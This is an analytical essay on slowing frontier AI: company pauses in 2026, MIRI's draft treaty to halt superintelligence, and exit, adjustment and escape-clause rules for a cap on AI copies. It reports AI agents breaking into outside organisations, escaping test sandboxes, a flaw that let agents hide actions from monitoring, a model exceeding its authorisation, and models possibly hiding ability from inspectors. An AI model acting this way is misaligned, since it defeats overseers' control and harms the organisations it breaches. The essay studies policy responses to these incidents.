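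In the second half of 2026, both companies paused some of their work even though revenue was higher than ever. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which companies show less restraint as they make more money.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of July that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later it said it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

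OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its closed test systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Later in October, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research described further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they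 had not verified the fixes.

The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These pauses had clear limits. On 3 September, between its two pauses, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers, two days after placing the model in its highest risk category for hacking. OpenAI addressed the danger by having the public version refuse advanced hacking requests, but it still went ahead with sales. The September pause also required little sacrifice. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, eleven days is about an eighth of the lead.

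### The call to slow down, and the White House accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One of his reasons was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry manage the pace together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the first of these proposals without waiting for anyone else.

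Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These could help outsiders find out what a company is doing, but none limits training or the number of AI copies. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

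### Anthropic's delay in November

In the autumn, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic came close to the situation its old promise was meant for. In a filing described in Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), it warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. The company also warned that its measurements lag behind events, so it might recognise an acceleration only afterwards.

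On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models.

Anthropic's 2023 promise would have required it to pause if it reached such a threshold without the required protections. Version 3.4 instead calls for more security research, fuller records of how the company develops its models, and risk reports that outsiders review. It would require a delay only in the first two situations in the table. With rivals a few months behind, Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead, and it would have difficulty showing that every rival had strong safety measures.

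In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) repeated that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued for slowing it down. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it had paused the general release of new advanced models as well.

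A six-week pause would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, so it was a much larger sacrifice than OpenAI's eleven days. Investors did not seem to mind. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the newly listed shares were up 8 per cent, though many things can move a share price in a day. Six weeks may or may not count as the extended and costly pause that would prove Mowshowitz wrong, and Anthropic may still lengthen it.

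Anthropic also began waiting fourteen days after training a new model before using it to research the capabilities of the next one, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Like any limit on what copies may work on, such a wait would be hard to check from outside, so it would depend heavily on evaluators inside the company.

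Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic can therefore end them without breaking its word.

### Did incidents do what pledges had not?

Three of the 2026 pauses, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, followed break-ins or escapes by the companies' own models. After such an incident, a company has to consider lawsuits, investigations and angry customers, and it may not trust its test systems until it has repaired them. This gives it a strong reason to pause during the repairs but little reason to continue the pause afterwards. OpenAI resumed training once it had fixed the problems it found.

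The November delay does not fit this pattern, if Amodei's account is right. It came within three weeks of Anthropic declaring its threshold met, and it was for the kind of work the threshold calls for, so the policy may have influenced the company even without requiring a pause. But the summer's incidents had also made everyone more cautious, and the timing cannot separate their effect from the policy's, just as it could not isolate the effect of revenue.

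Non-binding goals have had some effect too. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal did not require it to give up any business.

Critics see less restraint overall. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin lists deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research and the abandoned promise itself. Amodei answers with a list of sacrifices, including delaying a model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Both lists are largely accurate, and they suggest that Anthropic makes many sacrifices for safety but avoids those that would take it out of the race.

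### Whether conditional pledges are steadier

A pledge that depends on rivals is less likely to be broken, largely because it requires nothing in the hardest cases. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals applies only if all of them are careful, so the company could keep it for years without ever being restrained by it. If there are four close rivals, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of having strong measures, the chance that all four have them is 66 per cent. With ten such rivals, it falls to 35 per cent.

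Such a pledge can still do some good if rivals make the same one and can check each other's compliance. Each company then has a reason to be careful, because its carelessness would release the others from their pledges. The compliance condition in the first section relies on the same kind of threat. But Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack enough information to tell which situation it is in, and no rival appears to have made a matching promise to delay.

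Companies could begin with a commitment like the one on evaluators. It was unconditional and a fairly small burden, and Altman promised to match it within days. Evaluators inside several companies could then supply the information needed for a conditional promise to delay. A company would probably find it easier to be the first to accept inspection than the first to pause.

Amodei no longer thinks promises are enough, because one uncooperative company could endanger everyone. He wants a regulator that can block models that become more capable without becoming correspondingly safer, and he prefers this to a cap on computing power. An American law of that kind would remove the excuse that domestic rivals are careless, but it would not bind developers in China.

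## The draft agreement to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published their draft agreement in November 2025. They want to stop anyone from building *artificial superintelligence*, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft's fifteen articles borrow from many arms-control treaties and include rules on leaving the agreement, stockpiling chips and changing the limits.

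### What the agreement would limit

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers had used for models near the frontier in 2025. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²². Members would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in declared facilities open to inspectors. An owner of 16 uninspected H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

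Better training methods would soon undermine these numbers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, training that takes 16 H100s today would take a fifth of one in four years. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most personal computers, so some home computers would then be powerful enough.

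The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training and work on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues want the ban to cover better ways of running models too, because these let the same chips run more copies each year. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview and keep track of. But they admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers might escape notice, and that one discovery can matter a great deal. The *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, alone produced roughly two years' worth of progress.

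If the halt worked, it would also make the reward for running extra copies grow more slowly, because nobody would have a more capable model to copy.

### Leaving the agreement

Under Article XV, a party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The test is the same as the NPT's, but the notice period is twelve months instead of three, and the departing party does not have to give its reasons.

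During those twelve months it must help the others ensure that it cannot train or run dangerous AI afterwards. It must hand over its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. In an earlier version of the clause, *Article XV*, an international agency alone would have overseen this. The newer draft also gives a role to the members of an Executive Council, who at first would be only the United States and China.

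A state that withdraws from the agreement can still face what the draft calls Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Other states would normally start with sanctions, but they could escalate to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. Parties would agree in advance not to retaliate against these actions.

Scher and colleagues found no exit clause in earlier treaties that requires as much. A party that obeyed it would gain little by leaving, because it would have few chips left. A party that wanted to break the limits would therefore do better to hide chips or expel the inspectors. The clause would mainly help settle what counts as a breach. In 2003 governments could not agree whether North Korea had left the NPT lawfully or what they could demand of it. Under this draft, a state that left and kept its chips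 would clearly have broken the agreement.

Someone would still have to act on the breach, and neither the United States nor China could safely use force against the other. If one of them left, the other would have to rely mostly on the year's notice to prepare, and it might not get that notice.

The two leading members could also obstruct inspections. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, and the draft does not bar a member from voting when the site is its own. Scher and colleagues' draft partly makes up for this by stationing inspectors at declared facilities and letting each government use its own intelligence agencies. But the United States or China could still block a short-notice inspection of an undeclared data centre on its own soil, much as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can use its veto to protect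 itself.

### Limiting spare chips

Article VI, paragraph 7 deals with hedging by allowing the Executive Council to limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Factories could replace old chips and add a modest number of new ones, but no party could build up a stockpile that would let it break out quickly after leaving the agreement.

Because chips wear out, a limit on production eventually becomes a limit on the total stock. If factories made 2 million chips a year and each lasted five years, the stock would settle at 10 million. That would also limit the number of copies, at least until engineers found ways to run more of them on each chip.

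Under this paragraph, the Council "may" set a limit but does not have to, and because it decides by consensus, either the United States or China could block one. The limit also applies to the world's total, so one country could own 8 million of the 10 million chips without breaking the rule, and its rivals would probably not feel much safer.

Scher and colleagues are stricter about the machines that make chips. They worry that a country might join, build its own factories with the coalition's approval, and then leave. Every transfer of such equipment, even between members, would therefore need the Council's consent. They also want members to gather chips in a few places, partly because they would be easier to disable there.

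Even so, they accept that breakout time might be short, because the chips would still exist. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough of both. They rejected this option because people would lose the use of existing AI. Their agreement would in effect make every party with a large stock of chips a threshold state under inspection.

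### Changing the limits

Under Article III, a technical body can propose changes to the thresholds and definitions, which the United States or China can veto. Its director can make urgent changes immediately, but they lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. Article XIII lets the body test new models that members have trained within the limits, to check whether the limits are still low enough.

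Larger changes require amendments under Article XIV, which take effect once every Council member agrees. Other countries can only make recommendations. They would also attend a review conference every three years.

Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules, but it also makes limits harder to tighten. If training kept becoming three times as efficient each year despite the research ban, the ceiling would have to fall from 10²⁴ operations to about 4 × 10²² within three years. The director could lower it overnight, but the old ceiling would return a month later if either government withheld its approval.

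### The stronger options

Scher and colleagues do not claim that their terms would hold. They point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the NPT. They also say that leaders might fear a rival's secret project enough to consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. This is the early unravelling described in the first section, but caused by suspicion rather than a known date.

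For parties worried about withdrawal, they list three stronger measures that they left out of the draft.

The first is a set of mutual shut-off switches. American and Chinese officials would install them in large groups of chips, so that either government could permanently disable the other's. Either government could then respond to a breach within minutes, fast enough to stop a party that needed only a weekend to break out. The draft itself mentions remote shut-off, but gives control to the Executive Council, where the target could presumably veto its use.

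A switch that one government can use alone avoids the veto but could tempt that government to strike first, disabling its rival's chips and then running as many copies as it liked. The rival could retaliate only if its own switch still worked after its data centres had shut down. Each side would also have to worry about hackers finding the switch.

Another option is licensing. Factories would build locks into all new AI chips so that the chips would stop working unless several parties kept renewing their approval. A government could then respond to a breach by withholding the next renewal, without attacking anything. If licences lasted thirty days, a party that broke the cap just after a renewal would have almost thirty days of unrestricted use, which may be long enough to win for good. Daily licences would cut that to a day at most, but then any party could quickly shut down another's AI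 services over an unrelated trade dispute.

Scher and colleagues also expect secure licensing controls to need two to five more years of development. They hope engineers could add them to existing chips in one to two years, provided governments already knew where the chips were. Current chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners bypass the controls.

The third option is to keep important AI hardware in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew from the agreement. This might work for a middle-sized country. But few hosts could resist pressure from the United States or China, and neither is likely to keep its military's AI abroad.

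Licensing seems the most promising of the three for the two great powers. It gives neither a way to permanently destroy the other's chips, so a mistake would do much less damage.

### Would a great power sign?

Critics doubt that any great power would accept these terms. It would be helping to create a body that could restrain it, and it could not leave without giving up its chips. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused an American plan to put atomic energy under international control, even though the United States offered to give up its own bombs once controls were in place. The drafters acknowledge that they have no particular expertise in exit terms and little confidence in the ones they wrote.

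MIRI's main reply is that governments would sign only if their leaders already feared superintelligence, and that refusing would then look unattractive. MIRI says a country that joined could use AI chips and run existing models under supervision. If it stayed out, coalition members would refuse to sell it chips, ban imports of its AI services and perhaps sabotage any project they considered dangerous. Its existing chips would gradually wear out.

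That is a good answer for countries that buy their chips from others. It is weaker for the United States and China, which would control access. Scher and colleagues believe that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade both countries.

With the invented payoffs from the first section, this seems to depend on how leaders weigh extinction. A party that wins for good gets 10 a year, worth 100 today, whereas complying for ever is worth 30. If the party treats extinction as getting nothing from then on, racing looks better until the chance of extinction reaches 70 per cent. At 10 per cent, complying is better only if the party counts extinction as worse than minus 600, a loss twenty times the value of complying. Many leaders might count it that way, but one who thought the chance was closer to 1 per cent probably would not be persuaded, and the other party could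 not be sure what that leader believed.

An agreement between only the United States and China would also not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused without making others do the same, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. MIRI warns that if one country raced ahead and the others doubted they could stop it, they might abandon the agreement and join the race.

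### How the halt would end

The agreement has no end date, and its drafters think the halt might have to last for decades. Some critics object that it has no plan for ending the halt, and that banning so much AI research would slow the safety research needed to end it. They would rather let fairly capable AI systems help with that research under tight control.

Another objection is that such agreements may not last for decades. Some of these critics have run war games in which they often broke down. An agreement with even a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year has an 86 per cent chance of lasting five years but only a 40 per cent chance of lasting thirty.

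Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers might first need a track record of several years in solving problems with making AI behave as people intend. Experts would also have to agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls against misuse. Development could then resume in a single project under international monitoring. Defenders of the draft add that people in the future will know more and can make a better decision than any written into the agreement now.

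One advantage of leaving the end date open is that the parties have no known date to act ahead of. But the United States and China could disagree on whether the conditions for ending the halt had been met. Because the Council decides by consensus, the halt would continue until both were satisfied, and whichever country wanted to end it sooner would have to wait or leave the agreement.

### Two other drafts

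In 2023, Miotti proposed a treaty with the same ceiling on training but a much easier exit. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed earlier proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and then listed what their own treaty should contain.

| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Ban above 10²⁴ operations | Ban above 10²⁴ operations | Audits above a threshold, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable |
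| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 6 months, with reasons | No exit terms |
| Duty when leaving | Surrender or disable chips | None | None stated |
| Who changes the limit | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | A yearly conference, and later an international agency | Government AI safety institutes |
| Stronger models that already exist | May keep running | Banned | Not stated |

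Under Miotti's treaty, a country could leave after six months with all its chips. Governments would find that easier to accept, but the remaining parties would face a rival ready to break out the day its membership ended. Miotti's yearly reviews suit the pace of AI better than Scher and colleagues' conferences every three years, though the latter's technical body could act between them.

Scholefield and colleagues would leave the threshold to AI safety institutes, the public bodies in several countries that test AI models. The institutes could revise it, and if they judged a model too dangerous, governments would have to make its developer pause. This could be quicker than negotiating a new number. But governments would have to trust technical experts with a decision that could cost their companies billions, and it is not clear what would happen if the American and Chinese experts disagreed.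 The lack of an exit clause is probably just an omission, since the proposal is a list of provisions and not a finished treaty.

Only Miotti's treaty directly restricts copies of the strongest models. It bans possessing or using any model above the ceiling, which amounts to a cap of zero copies. Scher and colleagues considered it impractical to ban the use of models that anyone could already have downloaded. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ operations, and developers had released the weights of many of them.

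### Why the draft is not a cap on copies

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a party may run as many copies of existing models as its chips allow. If each chip can run ten copies, a party with a million chips could run 10 million copies, and a party with 200,000 chips could run 2 million. The first party could also move all of its copies from customer service to military planning without breaking the agreement. Production limits might slow the growth in copies but would not narrow the gap between the parties.

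Inspectors would mainly check that nobody was using the chips to train new models. One method relies on training usually needing much faster connections between chips than running a model does. If a data centre had only slow cables, its owner could not easily train models there but could still run about as many copies as before.

Inspectors would also have to make sure that the permitted copies were not doing banned AI research. Scher and colleagues admit that this is much harder than detecting training, and that they do not know how hard. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for such research to matter. By September 2026 Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, by the company's own measure, so a halt that began now would leave more capable models running than the halt Scher and colleagues had in mind.

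The draft contains one power that governments could adapt into a cap on copies. The technical body may limit how fast chips calculate or read their memory. This is meant to help inspectors tell whether chips are running AI or training it, but slower memory would also reduce how many copies each chip could run. The body could lower the permitted speed as engineers found ways to run more copies on each chip. It would need a new mandate to do this, because the agreement restricts AI activity to prevent superintelligence, not to keep the parties' numbers of copies in balance.

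### How near governments are

Scher and colleagues still wrote in the July 2026 conference version that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a near-disaster or a surge of public support, and suggests smaller steps in the meantime.

The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI to attack power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own AI chips. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about their most powerful systems and give notice of large training runs. Next, they would test inspection methods together while negotiating limits. They would wait until after that to sign the full agreement and persuade other countries to join.

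The United States and China have taken at least part of one of these steps. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. The channel resembles the secure channels in MIRI's plan. The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," The Express Tribune reported. The two governments planned another exchange by November, but it is uncertain whether it took place or produced anything. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits training, chips or copies, nor does the accord that American companies signed at the White House in September.

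Waiting for a crisis to create political will has a drawback, because Scher and colleagues expect an agreement to become harder to verify as chips spread to more places and models become more capable. A disaster caused by copies of an existing model might persuade governments to act, but the draft mostly does not restrict such copies.

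## Rules that might keep a cap on copies in force

A party may abandon an agreement that can't be adjusted as soon as it stops suiting them, but an agreement that is easy to adjust may soon restrain nobody. The legal scholar Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, treats this as the main difficulty in drafting a treaty. Governments join more readily, and accept stricter limits, when they know they can leave. But if leaving is too easy, they do it whenever complying is inconvenient, and partners who expect this make less effort to comply.

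Russia refused to loosen the ABM Treaty, and the United States left it. American officials raised their limit on computer exports so often that it covered fewer and fewer machines.

In the first section's invented example, a party gets 3 a year while both comply, 10 in a year when it defects alone, and 1 a year once both defect. It values each year 0.9 times as much as the year before. Defecting gains it 7 in the first year and loses it a discounted total of 18 afterward, so the cap holds until the payoff for defecting alone rises above 21. Each of the rules below would change at least one of the three payoffs or the discount.

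### How often governments leave

Governments stay in most of the treaties they join. Helfer counted 1,546 exits from 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, and only 3.5 per cent of the treaties had lost a member. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counted only cases where one state left and the others remained bound, and found 572 between 1945 and 2010, compared with more than 74,000 ratifications.

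Withdrawals from international organisations follow a similar pattern. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. Governments carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave, and about half of those that do leave later return. They often use exit to bargain. In 2018 President Trump threatened to pull the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail, and dropped the threat after winning lower costs for the country. A party to a cap on copies could likewise threaten to withdraw to get a higher limit, and the cap could erode as a result.

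Countries that are losing power are more likely to leave an agreement, because they expect their bargaining position to get worse. Under a cap on copies, the party more likely to leave might be the one whose AI is falling behind.

These averages include many organisations that deal with minor matters, so they are a poor guide to how long a cap on copies would last. Schmidt's estimate of the harm to a country that leaves a treaty is more useful. Over the seven years after an exit, the other members of the treaty ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the country that left, while non-members did not react this way. After exits from security and economic treaties, the damage spread to agreements on other subjects. This loss is real but probably small to a government that expects a large military or economic advantage from extra copies. The parties would need a stronger punishment to make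 the later loss as large as 18.

### Five exits from the landmine ban

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members. *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) reports that the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had jointly recommended leaving that March. The Baltic exits took effect on 27 December, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG, and Finland's followed on 10 January 2026 (Ukrinform, *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty*, 2026). Poland's was due on 20 February.

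All five countries border Russia, which never joined the ban and has the world's largest stock of these mines. All gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Estonia's foreign minister said the worsened security situation meant considering every means of strengthening deterrence.

A threat from outside an agreement reduces what members gain by complying. In the example, if complying became worth less than 1.9 a year instead of 3, the cap would fail even though the 10 and the 1 stayed the same. Several members may face the same threat, so they may leave together. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that exits do not usually spread from country to country but sometimes cluster in periods of geopolitical turmoil. The landmine exits fit this pattern, but Norway also borders Russia and stayed in, so a threatening neighbour does not make exit inevitable.

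The convention's exit clause may have encouraged these countries to leave early, because a member at war cannot withdraw until the war ends. Ukraine, which was already using mines against Russia, tried to suspend the convention in July 2025. The convention has no suspension clause, as the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* points out, and the other members rejected the attempt in December. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) argues that Russia's neighbours left while they still legally could. A cap on copies that barred withdrawal during a crisis could give its members the same reason to leave before one began.

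### Exit terms that take away the gain

Exit terms can reduce what a party gains by defecting. Suppose extra copies have become so valuable that a year of defecting alone is worth 30. The gain from defecting is then 27, and the cap fails. If a departing party first had to give up enough chips to halve that gain, the gain would fall to 13.5 and the cap would hold again. Scher and colleagues' draft goes further and would take away all of a departing party's large groups of AI chips.

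Such terms would be unusual. Helfer cites a random sample of 142 treaties, of which 60 per cent had an exit clause. Most exit clauses let a country leave without giving reasons, and the most common kind requires six or twelve months' notice. The nearest precedent is in investment treaties, many of which protect existing foreign investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after a country leaves. Investors can take the country to arbitration and, if it refuses to pay, try to seize its property abroad, but no court could collect chips from the United States or China.

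Exit terms also affect only a party that leaves openly and obeys them. A party that hides its chips still gets the full 30. If the terms are very harsh, governments may refuse to sign, or may leave before the terms take effect.

### Limits on spare capacity

A limit on idle chips also reduces the defector's payoff of 10, because the defector needs time to add chips before it can run extra copies. Suppose the other party takes a year to respond after the defector decides to break the cap. A defector with idle chips can run extra copies for the whole year. If it first has to spend six months buying and installing chips, it can run the extra copies for only half the year, so its payoff falls from 10 to 6.5 and its gain from 7 to 3.5.

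The best evidence for this rule is the 2015 Iran deal, which kept Iran's breakout time at about a year while Iran complied. Inspectors could see whether Iran was installing more centrifuges.

The rule works only if the other party notices the construction. If it notices nothing until the extra copies start running, the six months give it no extra time, and it will have no idle chips of its own to respond with. Each party could keep an equal reserve of chips under inspection, for use only if the other breaches the cap, but a party that broke the seals could have its reserve running within days.

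### Counting ability instead of copies

A cap of 10,000 copies restrains a party less as each copy becomes more capable. The parties could instead index the cap to ability, so that a copy able to do twice as much work counts as two. The table compares the two kinds of cap for a party with enough chips for 100,000 copies. One unit is the work of one of today's copies.

| | Work allowed | Work after breaking the cap | Extra work from breaking it |
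|---|---|---|---|
| Today's model, either cap | 10,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Model twice as able, fixed number | 20,000 | 200,000 | 180,000 |
| Model twice as able, indexed cap | 10,000 | 200,000 | 190,000 |

Indexing prevents one kind of erosion. It protects the 3, because each party continues to get the restraint on its rival that it agreed to. But it doesn't slow the growth of the temptation, and even adds to it slightly, which makes withdrawal a little more attractive.

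The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, uses a similar index. Governments multiply the tonnage of each chemical by its power to destroy ozone, add up the results and compare the total with the limit. A tonne of halon 1301, used to put out fires, counts as ten tonnes, and a tonne of the related halon 1211 counts as three.

Scientists can work out a gas's effect on ozone from its chemistry, and the manufacturer cannot disguise that effect. AI ability is much harder to measure, and under an indexed cap each party would want its models to do badly on the tests. A developer could train a model to hide some of its ability from inspectors.

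### Changing the number without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol also provides the best example of parties tightening a limit quickly. They can change the limits on chemicals already in the treaty through an *adjustment*. If they cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can approve the change, if they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The change binds every party six months after official notice, even those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. In practice, the parties have made their adjustments by consensus.

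In 1987 the industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs, gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, by about 1998. An adjustment in 1990 required them to end almost all use of CFCs by 2000, and another in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996. But adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 governments agreed to limit gases called HFCs, but the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

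Substitutes made the adjustments much easier to accept. Chemical companies such as DuPont were developing replacements for CFCs, and stricter limits created a market for them. As the replacements improved, the payoff for breaking the limits fell from 10 towards the 3 for keeping them, even as the rules became stricter. With AI, the obvious substitute for an extra copy is a more capable one, but an indexed cap would restrict that too. Chip makers would also lose sales each time the parties tightened the cap.

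Compliance with the CFC ban was also easier to check than compliance with a cap on copies would be, because running more copies on the same chips leaves no trace comparable to CFCs in the air. In 2018, scientists sampling the air reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

An adjustment procedure protects the 3 by keeping the limit useful, but when a cap has only two parties, no majority can outvote a reluctant one. The parties could instead reverse the default, as the snapback did for sanctions on Iran, so that the permitted number of chips would fall on a schedule unless both agreed to stop it. Neither could then block a reduction by refusing to vote, but a party that found the schedule too strict could escape it only by breaking or leaving the agreement.

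### Paying to break the cap for a while

Another way to save an agreement is to let a party break it briefly if it accepts a penalty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled this for trade agreements, where a government may suddenly come under pressure at home to protect an industry. Without such an escape clause, governments in their model must value the future enough to resist the largest temptation that could arise. If that temptation is 7, their formula gives a threshold of 7/9, the same as in the first section.

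An escape clause lets a government break the rules for one period, pay an agreed penalty and then return to compliance. Other governments do not retaliate, because they may want to use the clause themselves.

Suppose a party usually gains 7 by breaking the cap but would gain 30 in a rare emergency. Without an escape clause, it breaks the cap in the emergency, because 30 exceeds the later loss of 18, and the cap ends. With an escape clause that carries a penalty of 10, it complies in ordinary years. In the emergency it uses the clause, nets 20 after the penalty and returns to the agreement. If it left instead, it would still gain the 30 and avoid the penalty of 10, but it would lose the 18. The size of the emergency therefore no longer determines whether the cap survives. The penalty must be more than 7, or parties would use the clause every year, and less than about 18, or they would leave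 instead of accepting the penalty.

Governments used the main escape clause of GATT, the post-war trade agreement, 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Helfer cites research by Pelc showing that the intended penalties for using it, compensation and retaliation, declined until they hardly mattered. Instead, governments increasingly had to prove that their circumstances justified an exception, and others could challenge the claim, as they did with American steel tariffs in 2002. This is good evidence that an agreement can survive temporary breaches, but weak evidence that governments will penalise themselves for breaching it.

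Emergency clauses in human-rights treaties are another reason for caution. In studies that Helfer describes, democracies with strong courts generally explained which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments without such checks at home tended to omit these details and keep the suspensions in place for years.

An escape clause suits a temptation that comes and goes. If the gain from breaking the cap stays above 18, no penalty works, because parties will use the clause every year if the penalty is lower than the gain and leave if it is higher than the loss from leaving. A temporary breach may also have permanent effects, because a country can remove a tariff after three years but would keep whatever 100,000 extra copies had discovered or invented in that time.

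### Fixed terms with renewal

Governments often limit how long an agreement lasts so that they can learn how it works before committing further. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos modelled this in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). The less certain governments are about how an agreement will divide its benefits, the more they gain from a fixed term followed by renegotiation. A fixed term is less useful when they cannot tell whether the agreement or something else caused the results.

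Koremenos later tested a random sample of treaties in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* and found support for the link between uncertainty and fixed terms. In *The Continent of International Law*, she reports that a typical agreement has an end date, as do over 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones.

The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of its parties would decide whether to extend it for a fixed time or indefinitely. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a vote. They also adopted disarmament principles, a stronger review process and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. The extension removed the risk that the treaty would expire, but countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to withhold renewal if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. The opposite danger is that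 a treaty with an end date will lapse, as New START did with nothing to replace it.

The 0.9 stands for the weight the parties give to the future, and an end date reduces it. In the last year of a term, a party that defects loses later benefits only if the cap would otherwise have continued. With the payoffs above and one-year terms, the cap holds only if the parties think each renewal is at least 86 per cent likely. That threshold falls to 61 per cent with five-year terms and 41 per cent with 25-year terms. Short terms would suit the pace of AI better, but they require much more confidence that the parties will renew.

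### Sharing the gains

The parties could also raise the yearly benefit of complying above 3 as the temptation grows. If a party would gain 20 instead of 10 by defecting alone, complying must be worth at least 2.9 a year for the cap to hold. If it would gain 40, complying must be worth 4.9, and if it would gain 80, 8.9. Each additional 10 from defecting requires only 1 more a year from complying, because the party receives that 1 every year. These figures assume that the temptation then stops growing. If the temptation kept doubling each year, the yearly benefit would soon have to almost double each year too.

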